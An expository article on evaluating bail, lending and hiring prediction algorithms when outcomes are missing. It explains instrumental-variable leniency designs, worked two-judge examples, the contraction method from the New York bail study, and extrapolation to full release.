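# Using differences between human decision-makers to evaluate predictive algorithms when outcomes are missing

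## Why outcomes are missing and how random assignment helps

Courts, lenders, employers and hospitals use predictive algorithms to estimate how likely a person is to miss a court date, default on a loan, do well in a job or have a disease. The outcome an algorithm predicts is called its label. Such tools are common in criminal justice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the United States population lives in jurisdictions that use risk assessments in pretrial decisions, where a judge chooses whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail.

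The usual way to check a predictive algorithm is to compare its predictions with what happened in past cases. In these settings, however, an earlier human decision has often prevented anyone from observing the outcome. Nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have committed a new offence if released, and a lender that refuses an application never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes such data as selectively labelled, because human decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the new tool is supposed to improve.

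Disagreement among decision-makers partly makes up for the missing outcomes. When a court assigns cases by rotation, chance determines whether a defendant gets a lenient judge or a strict one. The lenient judge releases some defendants whom the strict judge would have jailed, and the court records contain their outcomes. Economists first used such assignments to measure the effects of decisions, such as the effect of prison on later earnings. More recently, researchers have used them to evaluate how well an algorithm predicts for people whose outcomes would have been missing if someone else had decided their cases.

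### Why accuracy on released defendants misleads

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) uses a notation that fits bail, lending and hiring. Each case has recorded features $X$, such as age and prior arrests, and unobservables $U$, which are facts the decision-maker saw or reacted to that are missing from the data. The decision $D$ equals 1 if the judge releases the defendant (or the lender approves the loan, or the firm hires the candidate) and 0 otherwise. The label $Y^*$ equals 1 if the defendant would offend after release. The data contain $Y^*$ only for cases with $D=1$.

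Suppose an algorithm $t(X)$ predicts which defendants will offend, and a court wants to know its error rate across all defendants, $P(Y^* \neq t(X))$. The released cases instead give the error rate among released defendants, $P(Y^* \neq t(X) \mid D=1)$, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of that rate more precise. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) describes selective labels as causing the same problem for mean squared error, true positive rates and false positive rates.

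Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, but 50 of them come to the hearing with a relative who promises to bring them back to court. The judge notices the relatives, but no clerk records them. If released, 10% of the defendants with a relative present would offend, compared with 50% of the others. The judge releases 40 of those with a relative and 10 of those without. Of the 50 released defendants, 4 + 5 = 9 offend, a rate of 18%, so an algorithm that assigns an 18% risk to everyone with this record fits the labelled cases perfectly. But if all 100 were released, 30% would offend, including 42% of the 50 the judge jailed. An analyst who used the algorithm to argue that the judge was jailing low-risk people would understate the jailed defendants' risk by more than half.

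Lenders can have the same problem. A loan officer who phones employers may approve applicants with short credit histories only when the call goes well. Most of those borrowers repay, so a model trained on their repayments rates applicants with short histories as safe, including those whose calls went badly.

The standard correction for an unrepresentative sample gives each labelled case a weight of $1/P(D=1 \mid X)$, so that a released defendant also stands in for similar defendants in jail. In the invented example, every defendant has the same record, so each has an estimated one-half chance of release. Every released case therefore gets a weight of 2, the 9 offenders count as 18, and the estimate stays at 18%. Weights that also used $U$ would be 1.25 for defendants with a relative present and 5 for the rest. The 4 offenders in the first group would then count as 5 and the 5 in the second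 as 25, which gives the true rate of 30 in 100. But nobody can compute these weights, because the data don't record whether a relative was present.

Reweighting by recorded features $X$ alone requires selection on observables, the assumption that these features account for every link between the past decision $D$ and the label $Y^*$. This is written $D \perp Y^* \mid X$, where $\perp$ means "is independent of". If the decision also depended on unrecorded information that helps predict the label, the assumption can fail, and a more flexible statistical model of $X$ does not fix this.

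Reweighting can also fail when judges use only the recorded features. If every judge jails defendants with a certain record, the chance of release for that record is zero and the weight is undefined. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard adjustments for sample selection often fail even without unobservables, and proposes using the experts' agreement instead. Chen and colleagues describe this approach as assigning an unfavourable label to cases that several decision-makers consistently reject. Assuming that these shared rejections are correct may be reasonable when the experts are good, but it is close to circular when testing whether the algorithm is better than they are.

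*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It obtains a single answer when labels are missing at random given the recorded features and every kind of case has some chance of being labeled. When the judge has information that the algorithm lacks, the paper obtains only a range of answers, and only for a particular choice of loss functions.

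### The assigned judge as an instrument

An instrument is a variable that shifts the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the label. Here the instrument is the identity of the assigned decision-maker, $Z$. In an early example of this design, Jeffrey Kling (2006) used the assignment of judges to study how the length of a prison term affects later employment and earnings. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2026) reviews the many later studies, which cover doctors, bail judges, patent examiners, child welfare investigators and loan officers. These designs are named after leniency, which here means the share of comparable cases in which a decision-maker takes the decision that reveals the label.

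The theory behind the design comes from *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994). Its key idea is to consider the decision that each available decision-maker would have made in each case. For two judges $a$ and $b$, these decisions are $D(a)$ and $D(b)$, only one of which is actually made. Four conditions connect the judges' records to the label.

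Relevance requires the judges to differ in leniency, that is, $P(D=1 \mid Z=a) \neq P(D=1 \mid Z=b)$. Researchers can check this directly because decisions are recorded for every case, including those with missing outcomes.

Assignment is as good as random if, with time and place held fixed, which judge receives a case is unrelated to the case's risk. In symbols, $Z \perp (Y^*, U, D(a), D(b)) \mid X$, where $X$ includes the court and the date. Holding time and place fixed matters because assignment may be random only within a group. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues explain that the US Patent Office first sorts applications by technology into specialist groups, and that only the choice of examiner within a group is effectively random. Comparing examiners across groups would confuse the leniency of examiners with the strength of their applications, and comparing judges across courthouses has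 the same problem.

Exclusion is the assumption that the decision-maker affects the observed outcome only through the decision under study. If $Y^*_a$ is what a defendant would do after release by judge $a$, exclusion means that $Y^*_a = Y^*_b$, so each defendant can be given a single $Y^*$. Chen and colleagues treat exclusion as automatic because the decision and the label together determine what the data contain. That is correct once each defendant has a single $Y^*$, but using a single $Y^*$ already assumes exclusion. A judge who attaches a curfew or a supervision order to release may change what the defendant does. Mueller-Smith (2015) found a version of this problem in criminal sentencing. Judges set fines and other penalties as well as prison terms, so comparing judges on prison alone also picks up the effects of the other penalties. Imbens and Angrist warn that random assignment does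 not protect against this. It can make the judges' caseloads alike, but the judges can still treat defendants differently afterwards.

Later research has disputed the last condition, monotonicity, more than the others. It requires that a more lenient decision-maker release or approve everyone whom a stricter one would. Formally, for any two decision-makers $a$ and $b$, either $D(a) \geq D(b)$ for every case or $D(a) \leq D(b)$ for every case. For example, if judge $a$ releases more people than judge $b$, then judge $b$ cannot release anyone whom judge $a$ would jail.

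Imbens and Angrist doubted that monotonicity would hold for human screeners. In one of their examples, two officials decide which applicants to admit to a social programme. The officials' identities probably don't affect how applicants fare, so exclusion is plausible, but monotonicity is "unlikely to hold if admission is based on a number of criteria." If one official cares more about need and the other about motivation, each will admit some applicants whom the other would turn away. Mueller-Smith reports this pattern among judges who were hard on drug offenders and easy on property offenders. The original paper calls monotonicity fundamentally untestable. Researchers have since found ways to test some of its consequences, but not the condition itself.

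### One ranking, several cut-offs

Vytlacil (2002), in *Independence, Monotonicity, and Latent Index Models*, showed that, given independent assignment, monotonicity is equivalent to a model in which each case has a single unobserved score $V$, each judge has a cut-off $c(Z)$, and the judge releases the defendant whenever $V \leq c(Z)$. In this model, all the judges rank the defendants in the same order and differ only in how far down the list they are willing to release.

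Cornelissen, Dustmann and colleagues (2016), in *From LATE to MTE*, call $V$ an unobserved "resistance" to treatment and convert it to a percentile. A judge with a leniency of 0.9 releases everyone up to the 90th percentile of resistance, and a judge with a leniency of 0.6 releases everyone up to the 60th. Defendants between the 60th and 90th percentiles are released only if they are assigned to the more lenient judge.

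The shared ranking doesn't have to be a good one in this model. Monotonicity would still hold if all judges ranked defendants by how nervous they look, which may have little to do with risk. It fails when judges disagree about the order. This makes the condition harder to believe when the decision-makers differ in skill, since a judge who reads defendants well will rank them differently from one who reads them badly.

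Vytlacil's result holds the recorded features fixed, so judges need to share a ranking only among defendants with the same recorded features. If judge $a$ is stricter than another judge in drug cases but more lenient in property cases, no common ranking covers the whole docket, but one may still exist within each type of charge. Mueller-Smith's solution lets the judges' influence on sentences vary with the traits of the defendant and the crime. It helps only with disagreements that are related to recorded features. Two judges who disagree about the value of a relative's promise, which no recorded feature captures, will still rank the same defendants differently.

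### Two judges and the cases between them

Suppose that a court assigns 100 defendants at random to judge A and 100 to judge B, with the results below.

| | Cases | Released | Offend after release | Rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 100 | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| Judge B | 100 | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Both | 200 | 150 | 24 | 16% |

An analyst who pooled the labelled cases would report that 24 of 150 defendants offend, or 16%. The difference between the judges contains more information. Because assignment is random, the two groups of 100 are alike in composition. Under monotonicity, judge A would release all of the 60 defendants in a typical hundred whom judge B would release, and 30 more. The 60 account for 6 offences, as judge B's record shows. The other 30 must therefore account for the remaining 12 of judge A's 18. Their rate is

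$$\frac{18-6}{90-60} = \frac{12}{30} = 40\%.$$

These 30 are the marginal cases, whose decision depends on which judge is assigned. Econometricians call them compliers, a term from medical trials. Judge A's 90 released defendants include them, but nothing in the file distinguishes them from the 60 whom judge B would also have released. The subtraction still gives the average outcome for these 30.

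The example treats the counts as stable long-run shares. With only 100 real cases per judge, the standard error of the 40% would be about 16 percentage points. Chance differences between the two groups enter the numerator, and dividing by a gap in release rates of only 0.3 magnifies them. Studies of this kind need either many cases or judges whose release rates differ widely.

The calculation also depends heavily on monotonicity. With every number in the table unchanged, it could be that in a typical hundred both judges would release 50 defendants, only judge A would release another 40, and only judge B would release the last 10. If none of judge B's 10 would offend, the 50 shared cases account for 6 offences and judge A's 40 for 12. The formula still returns 40%, but the true rate is 30% (12 in 40) among the defendants whom only judge A would release, and 24% (12 in 50) among all those whose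 release depends on the judge. We therefore cannot tell from these figures alone whether monotonicity holds.

Imbens and Angrist's theorem states the general rule. For an outcome $Y$ that takes the value $Y(1)$ under treatment and $Y(0)$ without it, their four conditions imply

$$\frac{E[Y \mid Z=a]-E[Y \mid Z=b]}{P(D=1 \mid Z=a)-P(D=1 \mid Z=b)} = E[\,Y(1)-Y(0) \mid D(a)=1,\ D(b)=0\,].$$

The right-hand side is the average effect of treatment on the marginal cases. They point out that without monotonicity, the numerator can be zero or negative even if treatment benefits everyone, because the losses to people whom the switch of judge moves out of treatment can equal or exceed the gains to people it moves in. With more than two judges, each pair has its own marginal cases and its own ratio. Their second theorem shows that the usual instrumental variables estimate is then a weighted average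 of the ratios for judges next to each other in leniency, with weights that are never negative and add up to one.

### From offence rates to an algorithm's errors

The theorem is about treatment effects, but it can also be applied to an algorithm's mistakes. Let $g(X, Y^*)$ be any measure of how badly the algorithm does on a case, such as the squared difference between its predicted risk and the label. The product $D \cdot g(X, Y^*)$ is known for everybody, because it equals $g$ for a released defendant and zero for a defendant in jail. We can therefore use the product as the outcome and release as the treatment. The outcome is $g$ with treatment and 0 without, so the effect of treatment is $g$.

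The rest takes two lines. Given random assignment and exclusion, the difference between the judges in the mean of $Dg$ equals $E[(D(a)-D(b))\,g]$. Under monotonicity $D(a)-D(b)$ is 1 for the marginal cases and 0 for all others, so this expression is their average loss multiplied by their share of the caseload. The difference in release rates is that share. Division gives

$$\frac{E[Dg \mid Z=a]-E[Dg \mid Z=b]}{P(D=1 \mid Z=a)-P(D=1 \mid Z=b)} = E[\,g(X,Y^*) \mid \text{marginal cases}\,].$$

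With $g = Y^*$, this is the 40% from the example. The freedom to choose $g$ is similar in spirit to Imbens and Rubin's *Estimating Outcome Distributions for Compliers in Instrumental Variable Models*, which estimates the whole distribution of compliers' outcomes rather than only the average.

An algorithm that gives every defendant in the example a risk of 16%, the pooled labelled rate, has a squared error of $0.84^2 = 0.7056$ for each defendant who offends and $0.16^2 = 0.0256$ for each who does not. Its squared error averages 0.134 over the 150 labelled cases. To find the average for the marginal cases, we first calculate each judge's total squared error per assigned case, which is 0.1454 for judge A's 18 offenders and 72 non-offenders and 0.0562 for judge B's 6 and 54. Dividing the difference by 0.3 gives 0.298. The algorithm's average squared error is therefore more than twice as large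 for the defendants over whom the judges disagree as for the labelled cases as a whole.

Some measures take an extra step. For example, the true positive rate is the share of eventual offenders whom the algorithm flags as high-risk. To calculate it for marginal cases, one uses the formula to count the flagged offenders, uses it again to count all offenders, and divides the first count by the second.

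None of these figures is the algorithm's loss on everyone, because 10 defendants in each hundred would go to jail under either judge. Cases that every available decision-maker would reject or detain are called never-labelled, because no assignment reveals their label. The rate for the full hundred is 18% if none of the 10 would offend and 28% if all of them would.

Chen and colleagues show that the same ratio also gives the label rate for everyone with a given record if and only if, among cases with that record, the unobserved factors that determine how much the choice of judge affects release are uncorrelated with risk. They consider the assumptions behind such exact answers too strong. The condition fails in the two-judge example, where the ratio is 40% but the rate for everyone cannot exceed 28%.

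Whether the missing tenth matters depends on the decision. Cornelissen and colleagues stress that, when people respond differently, the average for a whole population and the average for those whom a policy shifts are separate quantities that address different questions. A court that wants judge B to release as many people as judge A needs the average for the marginal cases, since those are the defendants who would be released. A court that wants an algorithm to choose from the full list needs more, because the algorithm might release some of the 10 defendants whom neither judge released. A method called contraction avoids this problem by starting with the defendants a lenient judge released and only detaining more of them. Other methods extrapolate from the lenient judges to the cases that nobody released, or give bounds, the range of values compatible with the data and the stated assumptions.

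## Comparing an algorithm with lenient and strict bail judges in New York

The best-known application of contraction is to bail hearings in New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether judges could have jailed fewer defendants, or had fewer miss court, by following an algorithm's ranking of defendants by risk. The 2017 working paper of the same title explains the method in detail. The data cover 758,027 defendants arrested between November 2008 and November 2013. The results are historical because they reflect the judges, bail law and prediction methods of those years.

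### The hearings, the label and the algorithm

At a bail hearing, a New York judge could release the defendant, demand bail money first, or order detention. Kleinberg and colleagues treated this as a single choice between release and detention. State law told judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, so the label is failure to appear. The researchers call this outcome "crime" for convenience, so their headline results about reducing crime in New York are about missed court dates.

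Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The algorithm was compared with judges who already had some statistical help. A local non-profit gave them a recommendation based on a simple six-item checklist, which included whether the defendant had a phone and a local address.

The algorithm used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. Its inputs were the defendant's age, current charge and past record, including earlier missed court dates, but not race. The researchers set aside 203,338 cases for a final check. They used 80% of the other 554,689 cases to train the algorithm and 20% to test it. They trained it only on released defendants.

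Among released defendants in the test data, the algorithm scored 0.707 on a common measure of accuracy, the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who missed court had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen one who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that this score is little evidence of whether the algorithm would improve decisions, because that also depends on how well judges already decide. Even a weak algorithm could help judges who released people at random, but a very accurate one could not help judges who already sorted defendants perfectly.

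The algorithm gave the riskiest 1% of defendants an average risk of 62.6%. Judges released 48.5% of them, and 56.3% of those released missed court. These releases may have been mistakes, or the judges may have known that the defendants were risky and still thought jail too harsh. The records contain the judges' decisions but not their estimates of risk, so one judge's caseload isn't enough to tell whether that judge ranked defendants badly or had a high threshold for detention.

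Comparing lenient and strict judges can help evaluate the algorithm when outcomes are missing. If all judges ranked defendants by risk as the algorithm did and differed only in their cut-offs, a stricter judge would jail the riskiest of the people a lenient judge releases. For this comparison, the researchers needed judges with similar caseloads.

Judges in New York heard whatever cases came up while they were on duty, rather than being assigned defendants by lottery. The researchers therefore compared cases only within cells defined by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week. For example, they compared cases from a Monday in a Brooklyn courthouse in February 2009 only with cases from other Mondays there that month. Within these cells, defendants' recorded characteristics were on average unrelated to their judge's leniency. This supports the assumption that assignment within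 cells was as good as random, although no such check can cover facts missing from the records.

Of 1,628 cells, the researchers kept the 577 with at least five judges, which contained 56.5% of the sample. They sorted the judges in each cell into quintiles by leniency. The most lenient quintile released 82.9% of defendants. The other quintiles' rates were 6.6, 9.6, 13.5 and 22.3 percentage points lower than that, so the strictest released about 61%. The gap between the extremes is wide enough to be useful, whether it is 22.3 points or the nearly 25 points that two of the researchers, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), later gave in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*.

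### Contraction step by step

The same five researchers had introduced contraction in *The Selective Labels Problem*, which applied it to data from health care and insurance as well as criminal justice. In the bail setting, contraction moves released defendants to jail on paper, but never moves jailed defendants to release. The effect of jailing a released defendant on missed court dates is known, because the outcome after release is on record and a jailed defendant cannot fail to appear. The effect of releasing a jailed defendant is unknown, because nobody saw whether that person would have appeared in court.

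Suppose judge A, the most lenient judge, has $n$ cases, and a stricter judge B has release rate $r$.

1. Take the defendants whom judge A released and sort them by the algorithm's predicted risk.
2. Remove the riskiest ones until only $rn$ remain. Call the remaining set $S_r$.
3. Count the failures in $S_r$ and divide by all $n$ cases:

$$F(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S_r} Y^*_i.$$

4. Compare $F(r)$ with judge B's failures divided by judge B's total number of cases.

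In the earlier two-judge example, judge A released 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 offended, while judge B released 60 of 100, of whom 6 offended. To match judge B's release rate, the analyst detains the 30 riskiest of judge A's 90. If those 30 include 14 of the 18 offenders, 4 offenders remain among the 60 still released, compared with 6 among judge B's 60.

The release rates have to match because any extra detention lowers the number of offences. Detaining 30 of the 90 at random would remove about 6 offenders and leave 12. The algorithm matches judge B if its 30 detentions include 12 of the 18 offenders, and does better if they include more. The analyst can also hold the number of offences equal and compare detentions. If the 20 defendants ranked riskiest include 12 offenders, detaining only those 20 from judge A's list leaves 6 offences, the same as judge B, with 70 people released instead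 of 60.

Contraction needs a binary label, such as whether a defendant appears in court. It also needs judges who differ in leniency and as-good-as-random assignment of cases, so that judge A's caseload resembles judge B's. It does not need monotonicity. Judge B might have released some people whom judge A jailed, but this doesn't affect the comparison because it uses only judge B's totals. Both judges may also have used information missing from the data, because the calculation uses only observed outcomes.

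The comparison still requires exclusion, which bail money could violate in New York. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that bail gives a defendant a financial reason to return to court. If strict judges set bail more often for the people they released, their low failure rate was partly due to the money, and contraction would understate what the algorithm added. If lenient judges set bail more often, contraction would overstate it.

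### Results for the stricter judges

Kleinberg and colleagues took the defendants whom the most lenient quintile of judges released and simulated detaining more of them, starting with those at highest predicted risk. They compared the results with those of each stricter quintile. All changes below are relative to the most lenient quintile.

| | Extra detention by judges (percentage points) | Fall in failures to appear under judges | Fall with the same extra detention, using the algorithm | Extra detention the algorithm needed to match the judges (percentage points) |
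|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient quintile | 6.6 | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 |
| Average of the four stricter quintiles | 13.0 | 18.7% | 32.9% | 6.3 |

The second quintile's extra detentions thus prevented about half as many missed court dates as they could have. The algorithm's advantage was smaller against the strictest quintile, but it needed only about half of that quintile's extra detentions to achieve the same reduction in missed court dates.

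The stricter judges' choices prevented more failures than random detention would have, but they jailed people from the whole range of predicted risk. Judges in the second quintile could have made all of their extra detentions from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only about a third came from that group. The rest were people with lower predicted risk, whom the judges jailed while releasing higher-risk defendants.

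The researchers also simulated a simple warning that would appear when a judge was about to release someone with a high predicted risk. With one plausible threshold, a predicted risk of about 40%, detention would have risen by 2.9 percentage points and failures to appear would have fallen by 11.8%. This calculation also only adds detentions, so it doesn't require any of the missing outcomes, but it assumes that judges obey every warning.

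### Whether the algorithm deserves the credit

Contraction measures what a lenient judge and an algorithm achieve together. In the example, judge A jails 10 defendants before the algorithm picks another 30. If the result is better than judge B's, judge A's choices may be the reason.

Suppose judge A notices something in court that the records omit, and jails 10 defendants who would all have offended. Judge B misses it and would release 6 of these 10, who commit all 6 of the offences among the people judge B releases. Judge B would also release 54 of the 90 people judge A released, none of whom would offend. Both judges' totals are the same as before, and contraction still finds 4 offences against 6.

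Yet judge B is at least as good as the algorithm at sorting the 90 people whom the algorithm ranked. Judge B would jail 36 of them and catch all 18 offenders. The algorithm jails 30 and catches 14, so with 6 more detentions it could at best catch the same 18. Its apparent advantage over judge B comes entirely from judge A's skill in choosing the first 10 people to jail, so a court that gave judge B the algorithm without those 10 detentions might gain nothing.

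Kleinberg and colleagues looked for this kind of skill by comparing judges. They trained a model only on defendants whom the most lenient quintile of judges had released, then used it to predict failures among those whom stricter judges had released. If lenient judges were better at spotting hidden risks, the people they released would be safer than people with similar records whom stricter judges released, and the model would predict too few failures for the stricter judges. But its predictions were close to the actual outcomes on average in each of the four stricter quintiles, and at all levels of risk.

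This is good evidence, though two effects could cancel out. If a strict judge uses any unrecorded information, the few people released at a given level of recorded risk should be unusually safe, which would make the model's predictions too high. If lenient judges screened defendants better, the predictions would be too low. But the stricter quintiles jailed very different numbers of people, so the two effects would have had to grow by equal amounts to cancel in all four. It is more likely that both were small.

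Their other check, which appears in the working paper, followed the same judge from one cell to another. Judges often released a larger share of defendants in some months or courthouses than in others. The researchers estimated the regression

$$Y^* = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 m(X) + \gamma_2\,(R_{\text{cell}} - R_{\text{overall}}) + \varepsilon,$$

where $m(X)$ is the algorithm's predicted risk and the term in brackets is the judge's release rate in that cell minus the same judge's overall release rate. They expected $\gamma_2$ to be negative if judges made good use of unobservables. The estimate was 0.012, with a standard error of 0.012. In other words, when a judge's release rate was 10 points higher than usual, the failure rate among similar released defendants differed by only about 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from no difference.

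The expected sign depends on why the release rate changed. If a judge released more people because that month's defendants had better unobservables, failures should fall, as the researchers predicted. But if the judge had simply become less strict and used unobservables well, failures should rise, because the additional people released would be riskier. An estimate near zero could again reflect a mixture of the two. The check also tests whether judges in general use unobservables well, and is weaker evidence about whether lenient judges use them better than strict ones.

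The researchers also trained a model to predict, from the recorded features, whether judges would release a defendant. Releasing defendants in order of that predicted probability, highest first, produced much better results than the judges' own decisions. This suggests that the unrecorded factors that made judges depart from their usual practice, such as their mood or the defendant's appearance, made their decisions worse on average.

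### Defendants whom the lenient judges jailed

Even if the improvement is due to the algorithm, a court cannot use contraction to learn what would happen if the algorithm released people whom the most lenient judges had jailed. In the two-judge example, the more lenient judge jailed 10 people. Suppose an algorithm choosing from all 100 defendants would release those 10 and jail 10 others who would not have offended. It would still release 60 people, but the number of offences could be anywhere from 4 to 14, a range that includes judge B's 6.

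In New York, the most lenient quintile of judges jailed 17.1% of defendants, so contraction cannot evaluate release rates above 82.9%. At lower rates, it evaluates only policies that keep those 17.1% in jail. Treating the result as the algorithm's own performance also requires assuming that the algorithm would have jailed the same people.

*Evaluating Decision Makers over Selectively Labelled Data* (Laine, Hyttinen and Mathioudakis, 2020) compares contraction with an alternative in simulations, where the researchers know the outcomes that would be missing from real data. Contraction is less dependable when the most lenient judge has decided few cases or is not very lenient. The alternative is a statistical model of the judges, the defendants and an unobserved factor that affects both decisions and outcomes. It fills in the missing outcomes, so it can evaluate release rates that no judge reached,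 but it needs additional assumptions. For example, Laine and colleagues require the unobserved factor's coefficients to be positive, because the data would not otherwise be enough to determine the model's parameters.

Contraction would be hard to use where release is rare, as it is in US immigration detention. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* studies a 2017 change by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement that stopped its risk tool from recommending release. Releases fell from around 10% of officers' decisions to around 5%. Unless some officers were far more lenient than average, an analyst would have outcomes for only a small part of even the most lenient officers' cases.

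### Re-ranking every defendant

The best-known numbers from the New York study come from a more ambitious simulation called re-ranking, in which the algorithm orders all defendants by risk and releases the safest, including some whom every judge might have jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues found that this could have reduced failures to appear by 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced the jailing rate by 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear.

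Re-ranking needs outcomes for jailed defendants, so contraction does not support these numbers. The researchers imputed the missing outcomes by giving each jailed defendant the predicted outcome of released defendants with similar records. They used separate parts of the data to rank defendants and to impute outcomes, so that the ranking would not benefit from errors it shared with the imputation. But the imputation still assumes selection on observables, so it would understate the risk of jailed defendants if judges had jailed them for good reasons that the records omit, such as a gang tattoo.

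One reason to think that this problem does not explain the whole result is that Kleinberg and colleagues found that most of the gain came from jailing risky people whose outcomes were on record. Re-ranking defendants at a fixed release rate swaps a risky released defendant for a safer jailed one, and they separated the gain from jailing the first from the gain from freeing the second.

The other reason is a worst-case check. Among defendants with predicted risk $\hat y$, let $R_L(\hat y)$ be the share whom the most lenient quintile released. Those released defendants did fail to appear at a rate close to $\hat y$, so the researchers kept that rate for this share of the group. For the remainder they assumed a failure rate of

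$$\min\{1, \alpha \hat y\},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means that the jailed defendants were more dangerous than their records suggested. In the most extreme version, every defendant whom the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court if released. The upper figure of 28% in the two-judge example rests on the same assumption.

Under this assumption, 58.3% of the gain in court appearances and 44.2% of the reduction in jailing remained. Re-ranking would still have cut failures to appear by about 14% at the same release rate. Random assignment makes this check much more informative than a guess about jailed defendants in general, because lenient judges released many of the people whom stricter judges would have jailed, and their outcomes were recorded. The full 24.7% reduction still depends on the imputation. Later research on New York bail has used differences between judges to estimate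 the average risk of all defendants directly.

The researchers repeated the re-ranking exercise with data on 151,461 people arrested for felonies in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. This time, they counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as a failure. The estimated gains were smaller but still large, at 18.8% fewer failures with the same release rate or 24.5% fewer people in jail with the same failure rate. In New York, the simulated ranking also outperformed each of the 25 judges with the largest caseloads. Logistic regression, an older and simpler method, also beat the judges, but the gains from the boosted trees were about 25% larger.

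### Other goals that judges may have

All these comparisons treat a judge who prevents fewer missed court dates as a worse judge. But judges may also want to prevent violence, treat racial groups fairly or avoid jailing someone who would suffer unusually badly in jail. An algorithm that predicts one outcome could therefore beat judges on that outcome while doing worse on others they care about. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. They chose to study bail partly because the law gives bail judges a narrow task. A sentencing judge must also weigh retribution, deterrence and remorse, so better predictions of reoffending would not be enough to show better sentencing.

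New York law told judges to consider only whether defendants would appear in court, but judges may also have considered public safety. Of the released defendants in the riskiest 1% for failure to appear, 62.7% were arrested again before their cases ended, and 4.8% were arrested for murder, rape or robbery. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that ranking defendants by their risk of missing court, while keeping the release rate the same, would also reduce arrests for those three crimes by 13.3%. An algorithm trained to predict those crimes could reduce them by 57.3%. Both estimates use imputed outcomes for jailed defendants, but the arrest rates among released defendants do not.

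The algorithm's effect on racial disparities depended on how the researchers designed the release rule. Under the judges' decisions, Black and Hispanic defendants and other minorities made up 88.9% of those jailed. The main algorithm, which had no information on race, would have raised this to 90.1%. The published study reports that a rule could reduce both failures and racial disparities, so predictions could be used without this increase.

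Researchers cannot check every goal in this way. Ludwig and Mullainathan later warned that the outcomes used to train justice algorithms often represent judges' goals poorly. In contraction, for instance, every extra detention counts the same, whether or not the defendant would lose a job. A judge who releases a risky single parent and jails a somewhat safer defendant without children may have ranked their risks correctly but also considered the effect on the children.

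The blog Summary, Judgment describes a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of Virginia judges who received risk scores for the people they sentenced. The judges generally gave longer sentences to people with higher scores, but they were systematically lenient with young defendants, whose risk of reoffending was high. Stevenson and Doleac concluded that the judges had goals besides predicting reoffending. An evaluation that counted only new offences would treat this leniency as a mistake, even if the judges knew exactly how risky those defendants were.

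## Estimating the risk of all defendants, including those detained

Contraction leaves out the defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimates the average risk of all defendants. If a judge heard a random share of a court's cases and released every defendant, the offence rate among them would equal the average risk of all the court's defendants. No judge in New York released everyone, but some came fairly close. The researchers therefore plot each judge's offence rate among released defendants against the judge's release rate, fit a line or curve through the points, and extend it to a release rate of 100%.

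### Extending the line to full release

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, define two quantities for each judge $z$:

$$\pi_z = P(D=1 \mid Z=z), \qquad \rho^h_z = E[\,h(X,G,Y^*) \mid D=1,\ Z=z\,].$$

$G$ equals 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white defendants. Judge $z$'s release rate is $\pi_z$, and the selected moment $\rho^h_z$ is the average of some function $h$ among the defendants whom the judge released. If $h = Y^*$, the selected moment is the offence rate among those defendants. Because the assignment of defendants to judges is as good as random, $\rho^h_z$ also equals the average of $h$ among all the defendants whom judge $z$ would release, including those assigned to someone else. If $\pi_z = 1$, judge $z$ would release everyone, so the selected moment equals the average for the whole population.

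In the two-judge example, judge B released 60% of defendants, of whom 10% offended, and judge A released 90%, of whom 20% offended. Extending a straight line through these two points to full release gives an estimated offence rate of 23.3%. The estimate is different if the 10 defendants whom neither judge released would offend at the same 40% rate as the 30 marginal defendants. They would then add 4 offences to judge A's 18, for a rate of 22% among all 100 defendants.

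Both answers come from extending a straight line through the two judges' figures. The first line uses offences per released defendant (10% and 20%), and the second uses offences per assigned defendant (6% and 18%). Two judges' records are not enough to determine which relationship is straight. With the first line, risk rises with each additional defendant released, which implies 5.3 offences among the last 10 defendants, a rate of 53%. With the second, the risk of each additional defendant stays at 40%. The two averages differ by only 1.3 percentage points, but the implied risks of the jailed defendants differ by 13 points. Any average from 18% to 28% would fit the records equally well.

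The first line would give an impossible negative offence rate for any judge who released fewer than 30% of defendants, but it only has to be accurate between the release rates of the most lenient judges and 100%. The closer those rates are to 100%, the less the choice of curve matters.

### Why judges don't need to rank defendants alike

Unlike calculating the marginal defendants' offence rate, extrapolation does not require monotonicity, because it uses only each judge's own totals. At a release rate of 100%, the order in which a judge would release people no longer matters.

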